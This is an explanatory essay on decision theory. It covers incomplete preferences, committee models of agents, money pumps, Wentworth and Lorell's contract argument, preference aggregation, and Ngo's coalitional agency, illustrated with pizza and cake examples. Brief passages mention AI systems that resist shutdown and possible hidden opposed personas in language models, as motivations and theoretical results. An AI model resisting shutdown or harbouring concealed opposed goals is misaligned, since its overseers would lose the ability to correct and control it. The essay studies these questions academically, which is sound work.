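In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. A small improvement does not settle a preferential gap. The committee has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, and it still has none if we replace mushroom with pepperoni, which David and John both prefer to mushroom. Forced choices can hide such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete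 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data developers use to align AI systems with human values generally come from people who had to pick one of two options and could not call them incomparable.

The gaps come from the committee's voting rule, since each member alone can rank every pizza. If David and John added their utilities, as the simulated animals' learners did, the totals would be 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy and 8 for sausage. The committee would then have a complete ranking and behave like a single maximiser.

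### Finding a committee for any set of preferences

Wentworth also argues the converse. For any finite set of options and any acyclic preferences over them, some committee makes the same choices by unanimous vote. One way to build such a committee takes three steps.

1. Record which trades the agent accepts. If a chain of accepted trades leads from one option to another, count the agent as preferring the second.
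2. List every complete ranking that agrees with those preferences.
3. Give each ranking to one member, and let the committee trade only when all of them approve.

If the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom, every ranking on the list puts pepperoni higher, so the vote is unanimous. If the agent has no preference between two options, the rankings differ on which is higher, so at least one member vetoes a trade in either direction.

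For the pizza menu there are three such rankings. All three put sausage first, cheese last and pepperoni above mushroom, but anchovy can go above pepperoni and mushroom, between them or below them. David's ranking, with anchovy above both, and John's, with anchovy below both, are enough, so the committee doesn't need a member who puts anchovy in the middle. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings that works the order dimension, which here is two. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

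This construction covers only choices between outcomes that are certain, and Wentworth leaves uncertainty as an open problem. Economists had already dealt with part of it, starting from axioms about preferences instead of from the absence of waste. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a version of standard utility theory that does not require an agent to rank every pair of options. One of its theorems was wrong as stated, and Aumann published a correction in 1964 that added conditions.

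Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over gambles on any finite menu, provided the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms. Each committee member compares the average utility of the gambles, and the committee switches only if nobody objects. David and John would not trade mushroom for anchovy, but they would trade it for a coin toss between anchovy and sausage. The toss has an average utility of 3.5 for David, compared with 1 for mushroom, and 2.5 for John, compared with 2 for mushroom.

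This treatment of gambles can have odd results. Suppose ham is worth 10 to David and 0 to John, olives are worth 0 to David and 10 to John, and sweetcorn is worth 4 to each. A coin toss between ham and olives is worth an average of 5 to each, so the committee prefers it to sweetcorn, even though it prefers neither ham nor olives to sweetcorn. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this by letting an agent prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper proves that this axiom conflicts with a standard one when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. It is therefore still disputed how an agent with such preferences should choose between gambles.

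### Choices that depend on history

If the committee starts with cheese and someone offers anchovy and then mushroom, it ends up with anchovy. If the offers come in the opposite order, it ends up with mushroom. An observer who knows the menu but not the order of the offers can't predict the final pizza.

Sometimes knowing the current pizza isn't enough to predict the committee's next choice. Suppose John once gave up a veto in return for a favour from David. When the current pizza is anchovy, the committee will accept pepperoni if David still owes the favour and refuse it otherwise. The favour is a hidden state, something inside the system that affects its choices but that an outsider can't see. Wentworth handles such cases by splitting one visible state into several. "Anchovy with a favour owed" and "anchovy with no favour owed" become separate options, and preferences over the full list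 of options can again be acyclic.

Financial markets are Wentworth's main real example. Traders' wealth depends on how their earlier trades went, and that wealth affects what they buy next. Two markets with identical prices can therefore hold different portfolios. The traders would never vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another. A market can be extremely hard to exploit even though it has no utility function of its own.

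Being free to add hidden states makes the theory easier to fit but harder to test. If an observer treats every history as a new state, no state ever recurs, and even an agent that trades in circles will appear to have acyclic preferences. The claim that a system has consistent preferences can be tested only when there is independent evidence for the hidden states, as there is for traders' wealth.

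### What the coherence theorems assume

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless a utility function describes its choices. Thornley examined the cited results and argues that none of them proves this.

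The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. According to this theorem, an agent's preferences fit the maximisation of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
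- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

David and John's committee violates only the first axiom. The theorem implies that no utility function describes the committee, but it doesn't imply that the committee loses anything.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't rule out the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit the maximisation of expected utility | They make no claim about dominated strategies |
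| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It makes no claim about preferences |
| Complete class theorem | An agent avoids dominated strategies only by maximising expected utility | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

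One reader replied under Thornley's post that the theorems are still relevant to coherence and that completeness seems reasonable to expect. The reader asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system that lacks completeness. Another reader suggested Wentworth's markets. The first reader liked the example but suspected that a market would look more like a maximiser if the model included trades over time. Wentworth and Lorell published a similar argument a few months later.

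Others answered that no real agent has complete preferences, because comparing every pair of options takes too much computation. An agent that filled the gaps carelessly might also create a cycle, which would be worse than a gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) supports the point about computation with a result by Camara, who showed that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly work out the choices that the axioms require. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any limited mind, but it doesn't apply to David and John, who have already compared all five pizzas and would still disagree about anchovy with more time to think.

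Thornley is right that the cited theorems do not establish the usual claim. Capable agents might still have complete preferences for some other reason, for example if agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

### Losing pepperoni in two trades

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to give such a reason in a 2022 book on money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. We can illustrate the money pump for completeness with pizza. Suppose an agent has the committee's preferences but picks at random whenever it has no preference. It starts with pepperoni. Someone offers to swap it for anchovy, and the agent may accept because it ranks neither above the other. It may then swap anchovy for mushroom for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with mushroom, although it prefers pepperoni and could have kept it.

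David and John are safe from this because they would refuse the first trade. Thornley points out that an agent can accept the first trade and still be safe if it never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. It has given up pepperoni, so it refuses mushroom and keeps the anchovy. This rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, since it never preferred mushroom to anchovy.

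Thornley argues that the rule never requires a sacrifice, as long as the agent has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming and plans ahead. The rule would forbid every remaining option only if the agent had given up sausage, say, for a choice between pepperoni and mushroom, both of which it likes less. An agent that plans ahead would not make that trade.

Gustafsson objected in a comment on the post that the agent has no reason to follow this rule when the second offer arrives, because pepperoni is no longer available and mushroom is no worse than any remaining option. He added that the agent could avoid the money pump just as well by completing its preferences. Thornley replied that Gustafsson's argument concerns what rationality requires, while the debate about AI concerns what advanced systems will actually do. Thornley has the stronger argument on that question, because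 if an agent can avoid a loss in two ways, the threat of that loss does not show which one it will adopt.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent may choose any plan that is still acceptable, unless it was worse at an earlier point than another plan that is still acceptable. In the example, the agent can keep pepperoni, switch to anchovy and stay there, or switch to anchovy and then to mushroom. The third plan is worse than the first, so the agent may follow only the first or second. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

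An agent that follows such a rule might gradually lose the gaps in its preferences. After trading pepperoni for anchovy, it will refuse mushroom, as if it preferred anchovy. Petersen calls this worry trammelling and argues that it comes from confusing the plan an agent chose with the plans it was free to choose. If the agent comes across options it had not foreseen, its freedom can shrink, but only up to a limit. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, its choice will remain open between at least as many options as there are groups.

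Wentworth objected that this only moves the change to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answered that if the agent faced the same choice again, it might pick the other plan, so it has no fixed preference for the first. Wentworth is right about how the agent will behave during one series of offers, but Petersen has a proof that gaps in its preferences do not force an agent into dominated strategies.

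### A contract that improves the odds

Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Why Not Subagents?* because Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that would not resist shutdown. They credit the AI researcher Nate Soares with persuading Wentworth that the 2019 argument was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell argue that David and John are wasting something after all, because both would do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

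John vetoes trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and the two trades together would get them there, so they could each agree to give up one veto. But if the second trade came up much more often than the first, David would lose a lot of anchovy and get little in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by choosing at random who gives up a veto, with the odds set so that the committee ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

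The post doesn't give these odds, but we can calculate them for a simple case. The committee starts with cheese and receives three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five pizzas. The table shows how many of the 125 possible sequences of offers leave the committee with each pizza.

| Final pizza | No contract | Only John gives up his veto | Both give up their vetoes | Randomised contract |
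|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 13 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pepperoni | 29 | 28 | 37 | 35 |
| Anchovy | 21 | 28 | 19 | 21 |
| Sausage | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |

Under the randomised contract, John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 7/9. They make the random draw once, when they sign. The expected number of series ending in anchovy is then 28 × 2/9 + 19 × 7/9 = 21, the same as without a contract. The only net change is that 6 of the 125 series move from mushroom to pepperoni. David and John disagree only about anchovy, so they both gain, and each member's average rises from 3.024 to 3.072.

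The contract also gives the committee a utility function, so it now acts like one agent that maximises twice David's utility plus John's. Cheese scores 0, mushroom 4, pepperoni and anchovy 7 each, and sausage 12. Because pepperoni and anchovy tie, a random draw can decide between them without any loss.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works for any finite set of options with "strong incompleteness", where the committee prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. Without this pattern, a utility function can describe the committee's choices by giving all unranked options the same number. So if a committee has no utility function, its members can gain from another contract. On this view, conflict between parts that can make such agreements is only temporary.

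The argument also leads to a prediction about markets. Most economists believe no single utility function describes most real markets. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if so, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts and keeping a share of the gains. But arranging contracts takes work. David and John each gain less than a twentieth of a unit, so they would be worse off if negotiating used up more than that for each of them.

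### What the contract depends on

The members have to know how likely each offer is. Suppose they sign the contract above, but pepperoni actually makes up 40 per cent of the offers, anchovy and sausage 20 per cent each, and mushroom and cheese 10 per cent each. The contract then lowers the chance of ending with anchovy from 14.6 to 8.1 per cent. David loses about 0.05 units on average, slightly more than he expected to gain. With these odds, he should have had about a 20 per cent chance of giving up the veto instead of 78. The members must also agree on the odds, although Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might help if they don't.

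Both members gain from the contract only if they sign it before they know which of them will have to give something up. If the committee already has anchovy, it will never end up with mushroom, so the contract would only make David give up anchovy for pepperoni, and he would refuse to sign. If it already has mushroom and faces the three equally likely offers, John would refuse, because the contract would often leave him with anchovy. For a mind whose parts already differ in what they control, it may be too late for such a contract.

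Something also has to enforce the contract. Suppose the committee has mushroom and the last offer is anchovy. John loses 1 unit by accepting and has nothing left to gain, so he will want to use his old veto. The parts of a mind can't go to court over a broken contract, as people can. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, natural selection or the training of a neural network could remove the veto by adjusting the preferences beforehand. This works if whatever does the adjusting benefits from the gains of both members. But removing a veto can also do harm, as it would if the scavenger lost its danger detector.

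The members are also inconsistent about the future. When they trade, they accept only immediate improvements, but when they sign the contract, they consider all the offers to come. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this problem, which does not arise if a far-sighted designer sets up short-sighted parts. For far-sighted members, the argument has to include a pizza's trading value as well as how much they would enjoy eating it. If many vegetarians want to exchange sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, David and John should both be glad to have mushroom. Mushroom's trading value falls as closing time approaches or if the vegetarians turn out to be rare, so the members would need to agree on a policy for changing circumstances instead of one fixed ranking.

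The committee still needs the contract even if its members have foresight. In the example, the committee is equally likely to get sausage later whether it has anchovy or pepperoni now, so David has no reason to give up anchovy, however far ahead he looks.

### Better odds but never a better pizza

The contract makes mushroom less likely and pepperoni more likely, but it never changes the result of a particular series of offers from mushroom to pepperoni. Without a contract, the committee ends with mushroom only if nobody offers pepperoni or sausage. In those cases the contract can only replace mushroom with anchovy. In other cases it replaces anchovy with pepperoni, or occasionally pepperoni with anchovy. So whatever the offers are, the contract only replaces a pizza with one that the committee can't rank against it.

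Whether an agent with the committee's preferences must want the contract therefore depends on a disputed principle. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* compares two candidates. Under Statewise Maximality, an agent may reasonably decline to switch gambles if its current one is guaranteed not to turn out worse, so the committee may refuse the contract. Under Stochastic Dominance, an agent must prefer the gamble with better chances of the results it prefers, so the committee should accept. The paper argues for Stochastic Dominance, which supports Wentworth and Lorell's position.

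David and John would sign under either principle, because each has complete preferences and expects a higher average. The dispute matters for a single mind that has gaps in its preferences but no members. Its only reason to sign is that the odds improve, and it knows it will never be able to identify an occasion when it got something better.

Even if Stochastic Dominance is correct, the contract shows less than Wentworth and Lorell claim. The waste comes from the committee's rule of keeping its current pizza whenever the members disagree, not from its gaps. An agent with the same gaps could follow Petersen's rule instead. If it compared plans by both David's and John's average utilities, it would discard the plan without a contract at the start, since the contract does better on both. It could then choose freely among the remaining plans, some better for David and some better for John. Petersen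 therefore doubts that an agent using this rule would gain anything by committing itself in advance.

### Whether the members exist

The committee began as a way of describing choices, and it can describe them correctly even if nothing like it exists in the mind. Suppose one person, Anna, changes her pizza only when the new one is clearly better and otherwise keeps what she has. She could make exactly the same choices as David and John without any inner vote. Her choices also don't determine how many members the imaginary committee has. Two rankings are enough to reproduce her choices, but three are consistent with them, or five if ties are allowed. In a discussion with Petersen about a case with the same structure, Wentworth wanted only as many subagents as the preferences require, while Petersen's method included all five.

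Wentworth would also bet that if a future AI could read a person's preferences from a complete map of the brain, it would find several separate optimisers that negotiate. The mathematics doesn't support this bet, because it applies to Anna as well as to the committee. The bet needs evidence that particular parts of the brain pass Spurrett's test for subagents. The idea that these parts decide unanimously would also need support, because a brain might settle disagreements by majority or by strength. One reader of the post suggested that a brain may look like a unanimous committee if we count only the parts strong enough to block a given decision.

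Whether the committee members are real also affects the contract. Petersen points out that a group of subagents that cannot agree differs from a single agent whose preferences have gaps. Wentworth expects the two to behave alike, with the single agent committing itself to whatever the subagents would have negotiated, but says he has not worked through the mathematics. David and John each have a reason to propose the contract, since each wants more of what he likes, but Anna is a single agent and has no subagents to propose it.

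## Whether disagreeing parts would merge

David and John disagreed about anchovy, but they agreed on how likely each offer was. That agreement let them sign a contract that made them act like a single maximiser. Parts of a mind may also disagree about probabilities. One part might want a long walk and expect sunshine, while another wants to stay in and expects rain. If the mind could redesign itself, it might merge the two into one agent with a single set of forecasts and a single utility function, or it might leave them to bargain each weekend.

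### The case for tidying up

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a well-known case for merging. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. His March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the reasoning in four steps.

1. A change to a system's own software affects everything it does afterwards. A change that accidentally altered its goals would be very bad by the standard of its present goals.
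2. Later versions will modify themselves too, so the system has reason to make its goals explicit before they do.
3. Realistic goals conflict. A robot built to play both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh one against the other, and a utility function provides it.
4. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation. Cyclic preferences, for example, could keep it driving around between Memphis, New York and Chicago, wasting fuel.

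Rivals in a market or an ecosystem exploit only the weaknesses they have already found. A system that inspects its own design can also look for weaknesses its rivals haven't found, and Omohundro expects it to remove them if that doesn't take too many resources.

The fourth step is too strong. Thornley's objection to the coherence theorems applies here, since an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid every sure loss. *AI prediction case study 5* adds that even if inconsistent agents can be exploited, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. Exploitation would have to be likely and harmful enough to justify the work of preventing it.

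Omohundro also allows exceptions to the rule that a system will protect its utility function. A system might gain by adding a taste for costly revenge and letting others know about it, because this would deter attacks. Parts of a mind could presumably deter one another in the same way, and a part that had made itself stubborn like this would be harder to merge.

### By whose preferences?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, asks why an inconsistent agent would want to become more consistent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. This leaves it a dollar poorer, but it didn't mind either trade, and its preferences imply that $1 and $2 are equally good. By the same reasoning, it may value all sums of money equally, and it could approve of becoming less consistent as readily as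 more consistent. Grace observes that people seem to grow more consistent with time, and wants an explanation that would also apply to minds very unlike ours.

Her question is easier to answer for a mind whose parts are each consistent. Omohundro remarks that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are rational by themselves. The road trip can illustrate this, with three parts that vote on where to go:

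- The first ranks Memphis above New York and New York above Chicago.
- The second ranks New York above Chicago and Chicago above Memphis.
- The third ranks Chicago above Memphis and Memphis above New York.

Two of the mind's three parts prefer Memphis to New York, two prefer New York to Chicago, and two prefer Chicago to Memphis. If the parts consider only the next trip each time they vote, the mind will drive from Chicago to New York, on to Memphis and back to Chicago. It will then have less fuel than when it started, which all three parts consider worse. Each part's own consistent preferences therefore give it a reason to change the voting system. The parts may still disagree about the replacement, since each would like to pick the city.

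### Merging with shared forecasts

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a merged group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The theorem assumes that the members all maximise expected utility and agree on every probability. It also assumes that the group maximises expected utility, prefers whatever all its members prefer, and is indifferent whenever they all are. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) describes the theorem as the starting point for later work on rational groups.

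Suppose Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. A coin toss for the whole cake is then worth 15 to each of them. Suppose sharing a smaller cake would also be worth 15 to each. Both are indifferent between the toss and the shared cake, so the group must be too. Because the toss gives an equal chance of "30 for Alice" and "30 for Bob", the group's value for "15 each" must be exactly halfway between its values for those two outcomes. By the same reasoning for other combinations, the group's value must always be a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values, with no bonus for equal shares.

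With equal weights, splitting the full-sized cake in half scores 20 + 20 = 40 and giving it all to one person scores 30, so the group splits it. Alice gets the whole cake only if her weight is more than twice Bob's.

The theorem does not determine the weights, so the members still have to settle them. Once they have, the group no longer needs votes or vetoes. In the pizza committee, the contract gave David twice John's weight.

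### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The theorem fails when forecasts differ. Dietrich gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Both value not fighting at 0. The first is afraid of dying, while the second cares only about winning.

| | Value if the first man wins | Value if the second man wins | Chance that the first man wins | Expected value of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 85% | 0.10 |
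| Second man | 0 | 1 | 15% | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 0.5 | −2 | 50% | −0.75 |

Both men want to fight, but an agent with their average values and average beliefs would refuse. Each man wants to fight only because he expects to win. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity because it rests on conflicting beliefs.

Other ways of averaging don't solve the problem. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved that, under some technical conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences must adopt one member's preferences. Under a stricter unanimity requirement, no solution exists. According to the abstract of the 1993 version, exceptions are possible when members' utilities or probabilities are related in special ways. Letting the members be something other than expected-utility maximisers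 doesn't help either. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, finds that for a wide class of preferences, consistent merging is impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility and shares the same beliefs.

Dietrich weakens the unanimity requirement, so that the group has to respect a unanimous preference only when its members agree on all the probabilities. Merging is then possible, but the two men's beliefs need a different kind of average. Suppose the second man could win either by being stronger or by having a better weapon, and both men then learn that his weapon is no better. With the original kind of average, the group had planned to fight in that case, because its probabilities gave the duel an expected value of 0.08. But when the men revise their beliefs and the group averages them again, the expected value is −0.19 and the group backs out.

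The geometric average avoids this. For two people, it multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they add up to one. The group then gets the same answer, an 80 per cent chance that the first man wins, whether it averages its members' beliefs before or after the news. Dietrich proves that a group can be consistent over time like this only if it takes an ordinary average of values and a geometric average of beliefs, with any weights.

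Before the news, this group would also refuse the duel that both men want. Someone designing a mind from outside might welcome that, but the parts would not agree to such a merger if each judged it by its own forecasts.

### Weights that follow the forecasts

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what policy people, companies or states would agree to if they built one machine to act for them all. The mathematics works equally well for parts of a mind. The parties want an efficient policy, meaning one that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for another. Critch proves that such a policy must shift weight towards whichever party's forecasts turn out better. Each party's new weight is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened.

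Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9 while Bob puts it at 0.3. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.75 and 0.25. We can apply the new weights to the cake, which is worth the same to both in any weather.

| Weather | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Best use of the cake |
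|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.75 | 0.25 | All to Alice |
| No rain | 0.125 | 0.875 | All to Bob |

The policy amounts to a bet. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it and Bob expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, while sharing the cake would give each of them 20. In Critch's version, each is 90 per cent sure of a different colour for the cake, so both expect 27. He proves that no policy with fixed weights does as well for both. If their forecasts were closer, with Alice putting the chance of rain at 0.6 and Bob at 0.4, their weights after rain would also be 0.6 and 0.4. Alice's weight would then be too small for the policy to give her the whole cake, so they would share it. Sharing would be better for both, because each would expect only 18 from a bet.

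The proof treats the weights as probabilities. Suppose a single agent isn't sure which of two worlds it is in. In one, Alice's forecasts are right and her utility function is the one to pursue. In the other, the same is true of Bob's. A policy is efficient for Alice and Bob exactly when it is best for this agent under some starting probabilities for the two worlds. The agent updates those probabilities with each observation, which is why the weights change. Critch suggests that a person with a mind like this might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question by looking at the world.

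This avoids Mongin's result by giving up part of what merging was supposed to achieve. The machine follows one policy, but it judges Alice's interests by Alice's beliefs and Bob's by Bob's for as long as it runs. If both parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

The shifts can also be drastic. If Alice and Bob each repeat their forecasts every day and it rains for five days, her weight is 243 times his. Bob accepted this in advance because he thought five days of rain in a row had about a 0.2 per cent chance.

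### What the bet costs

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the rain. If the real chance of rain is 0.5, the bet gives each of them 15 on average, which is less than they would have had by sharing the cake. Both also do worse than sharing if the real chance is anywhere else between one third and two thirds. A designer or natural selection favors minds according to their actual results, so a mind whose parts compare evidence would do better than one whose parts bet.

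Critch assumes that each party already knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change its mind. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic when Bob has seen things that Alice has not. Alice might then trade some of her weight for his information. Brain systems with private information, such as the planner and the doer, do not meet the assumption.

Efficiency alone is also a weak requirement. A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is efficient, because any change in Bob's favour would make her worse off. Bob will agree to a deal only if it gives him at least what he could get without it. He has a reason to exaggerate how much that is, and he may also misreport his beliefs and values.

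Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that contracts like this help only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. If Bob can still insist on half the cake when it rains, breaking the agreement gets him 20 instead of 0. If Alice expects this, she won't bet, and they are back to sharing. The owners of a machine avoid this problem if it carries out a fixed policy, but parts of a mind still face it if they can each block an action.

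### A merger that benefits every part

A newer line of work drops the distinction between forecasts and aims. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo represent an agent as a list of probabilities for the outcomes it might bring about, and treat a higher probability as a stronger preference. They combine agents by logarithmic pooling, which is Dietrich's geometric average with adjustable weights. For agents with probabilities P₁(o), P₂(o) and so on, and weights β₁, β₂ and so on that add up to one, the pool gives outcome o the probability

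P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The agent gains from joining a pool if its average welfare is higher when the pool picks the outcome than when it picks alone. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose the logarithm because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. Such models turn total scores into probabilities, so combining the scores of several models is the same as logarithmic pooling.

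With only two outcomes, two agents that differ can't both gain. An agent gains only if the pool raises the probability of the outcome it favours above the agent's own estimate. But the pooled probability always falls between the two agents' estimates, so both lose if they favour different outcomes. If they favour the same outcome, and give it 90 and 60 per cent, an equal pool gives it about 79 per cent, so the second agent gains and the first loses.

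A third outcome makes it possible for both parts to gain. In this example, which isn't from their paper, two parts of a person have the same favourite outcome but different second choices.

| Outcome | First part | Second part | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 90% | 90% | 93.75% |
| Rest | 9% | 1% | 3.125% |
| Play | 1% | 9% | 3.125% |

Each part rates the other's second choice poorly, which makes that choice less likely and work more likely. The average welfare of each part rises from −0.358 to −0.318. Ordinary averaging of the probabilities would give 90, 5 and 5 per cent and lower the welfare of both to −0.445. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that with ordinary averaging, which they compare to picking a dictator at random, no group can make one member better off without making another worse off.

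Some agents are provably incompatible, so no choice of weights benefits them all. Even when an agent gains from joining a group, some of its parts may not. For example, a person may be better off in a productive team while the part of them that wants to sleep is worse off.

The measure of welfare limits what these results show about merging. The first part in the table gains because the pool chooses work more often than that part would alone. But if the part could choose work every time, its welfare would be −0.105, better than anything the pool offers. The gain depends on assuming that each part can't change its own random behaviour. That assumption may suit a language model, which samples words from its probabilities, but the gain doesn't give a capable maximiser a reason to merge.

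Pooling can also preserve opposition. Suppose training raises the weight of a helpful persona in a language model but keeps the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that if the other helpful personas keep their weight, and the increase is large compared with the permitted change in behaviour, then the weight of some opposed persona must rise to offset the increase. They present this as a baseline for theory and do not claim to have found such personas in any particular model.

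### Ngo's two positions

Richard Ngo, one of the three authors, has given reasons to expect both merging and lasting bargains. In an earlier series of essays, he argued that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematic, meaning they will follow from a few simple principles. An agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to settle disputes will have trouble acting consistently. It will also keep meeting cases its goals don't clearly cover, and a general principle handles those better than a growing list of exceptions. If this process goes far enough, the agent ends up with one very simple goal, such as filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern.

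One objection is that a simpler description needn't mean a simpler goal. An agent that has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers up to 10 may learn to describe this as picking an even number, which shortens the description without changing the agent's choices. Ngo replied that many goals can't be translated so neatly. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that it is round has to replace that goal, probably with one that is simple in their new picture of the world. Both points hold for some goals, so learning more could simplify a mind's aims without reducing them to one.

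*Coalitional agency*, a later essay by Ngo, describes what might stop the process. An agent's present goals would suffer from being replaced, so they have reason to resist. Ngo makes three assumptions:

- Goals behave like subagents that look after their own interests.
- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, which has to bargain with the rest.
- Outside pressures affect each goal's bargaining position but don't decide the result.

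On this view, a fairly stupid subagent can keep its influence after others have become much cleverer, because it secured that influence early. Ngo compares this to the effect of childhood goals on an adult. An agent with one simple goal is a special case in which the drive to be systematic is strong enough to win every negotiation.

Nothing outside the agent enforces these bargains, and later versions of the agent will often be tempted to break promises that earlier, more ignorant versions made. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Keeping old promises may also get easier as an agent gains capabilities and resources.

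Ngo has since suggested how such a coalition might make decisions. Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities is inflexible. If Alice and Bob each valued cake in proportion to its amount, this method would either give all of it to one of them or rate every division as equally good. It also requires members to report their utilities honestly, when they have reasons to lie. Ngo therefore prefers procedures in which members do best by following the rules. The standard example is "I cut, you choose", which gives the cutter a reason to make the pieces equal. For a mind, Ngo proposes combining forecasts through a betting market, choosing plans by auction, much as the Hayek machine did, and settling values by vote.

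### Objections to coalitions

Some critics of this proposal restate the argument for unity, in which a single agent copies whatever a coalition would do. Another points out that two merging AI systems would want an efficient deal, and that efficient deals are the ones that produce an expected-utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin toss to decide which one. Someone who valued the cake strictly by the amount would gladly accept an even chance of twice as much plus a crumb, so the all-or-nothing result would be no loss to them.

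Others doubt that a coalition would last. Its members might pick a leader at random and become a single maximiser. The Portuguese man o' war may be a precedent. It is a colony of specialised organisms that depend on one another so completely that it looks and acts like a single jellyfish. Chess programs also play very well without having subagents in any useful sense, so intelligence in general can't require them.

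Ngo answered that these arguments assume ideal bargaining. In practice, if a deal gives the cake to whoever takes fewer resources to supply, both sides have a reason to lie about the resources they take, and the loser has a strong reason to back out. Ngo also called a random leader very inefficient. With the earlier values of 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one, a random leader gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, while sharing gives them 20. But this objection to a random leader holds only when the members can gain from compromise. If they valued cake in proportion to its amount, a random leader would do as well on average as an even split.

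Ngo agrees that coalitions and maximisers would act alike if they could plan perfectly. When they can't, a coalition lets a part object to a plan it can't fully analyse. One part may have a clever, complicated scheme, while another has only a rule of thumb, learned from experience, that such schemes fail. Merging the two into one way of thinking could lose the warning. This is the most convincing reason to keep the parts separate, but it concerns what they know and doesn't require them to have different aims.

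The theory is unfinished. *Coalitional agency* describes its own idea as speculative and vague, and one reader objected that the essay doesn't explain what a goal is or why coalitions form. Ngo has also said that the theory needs much more mathematical structure. No theorem yet shows that bargaining parts would settle on markets, auctions and votes, or that a mind built this way would outperform a merged one.

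### What favours merging and what favours bargaining

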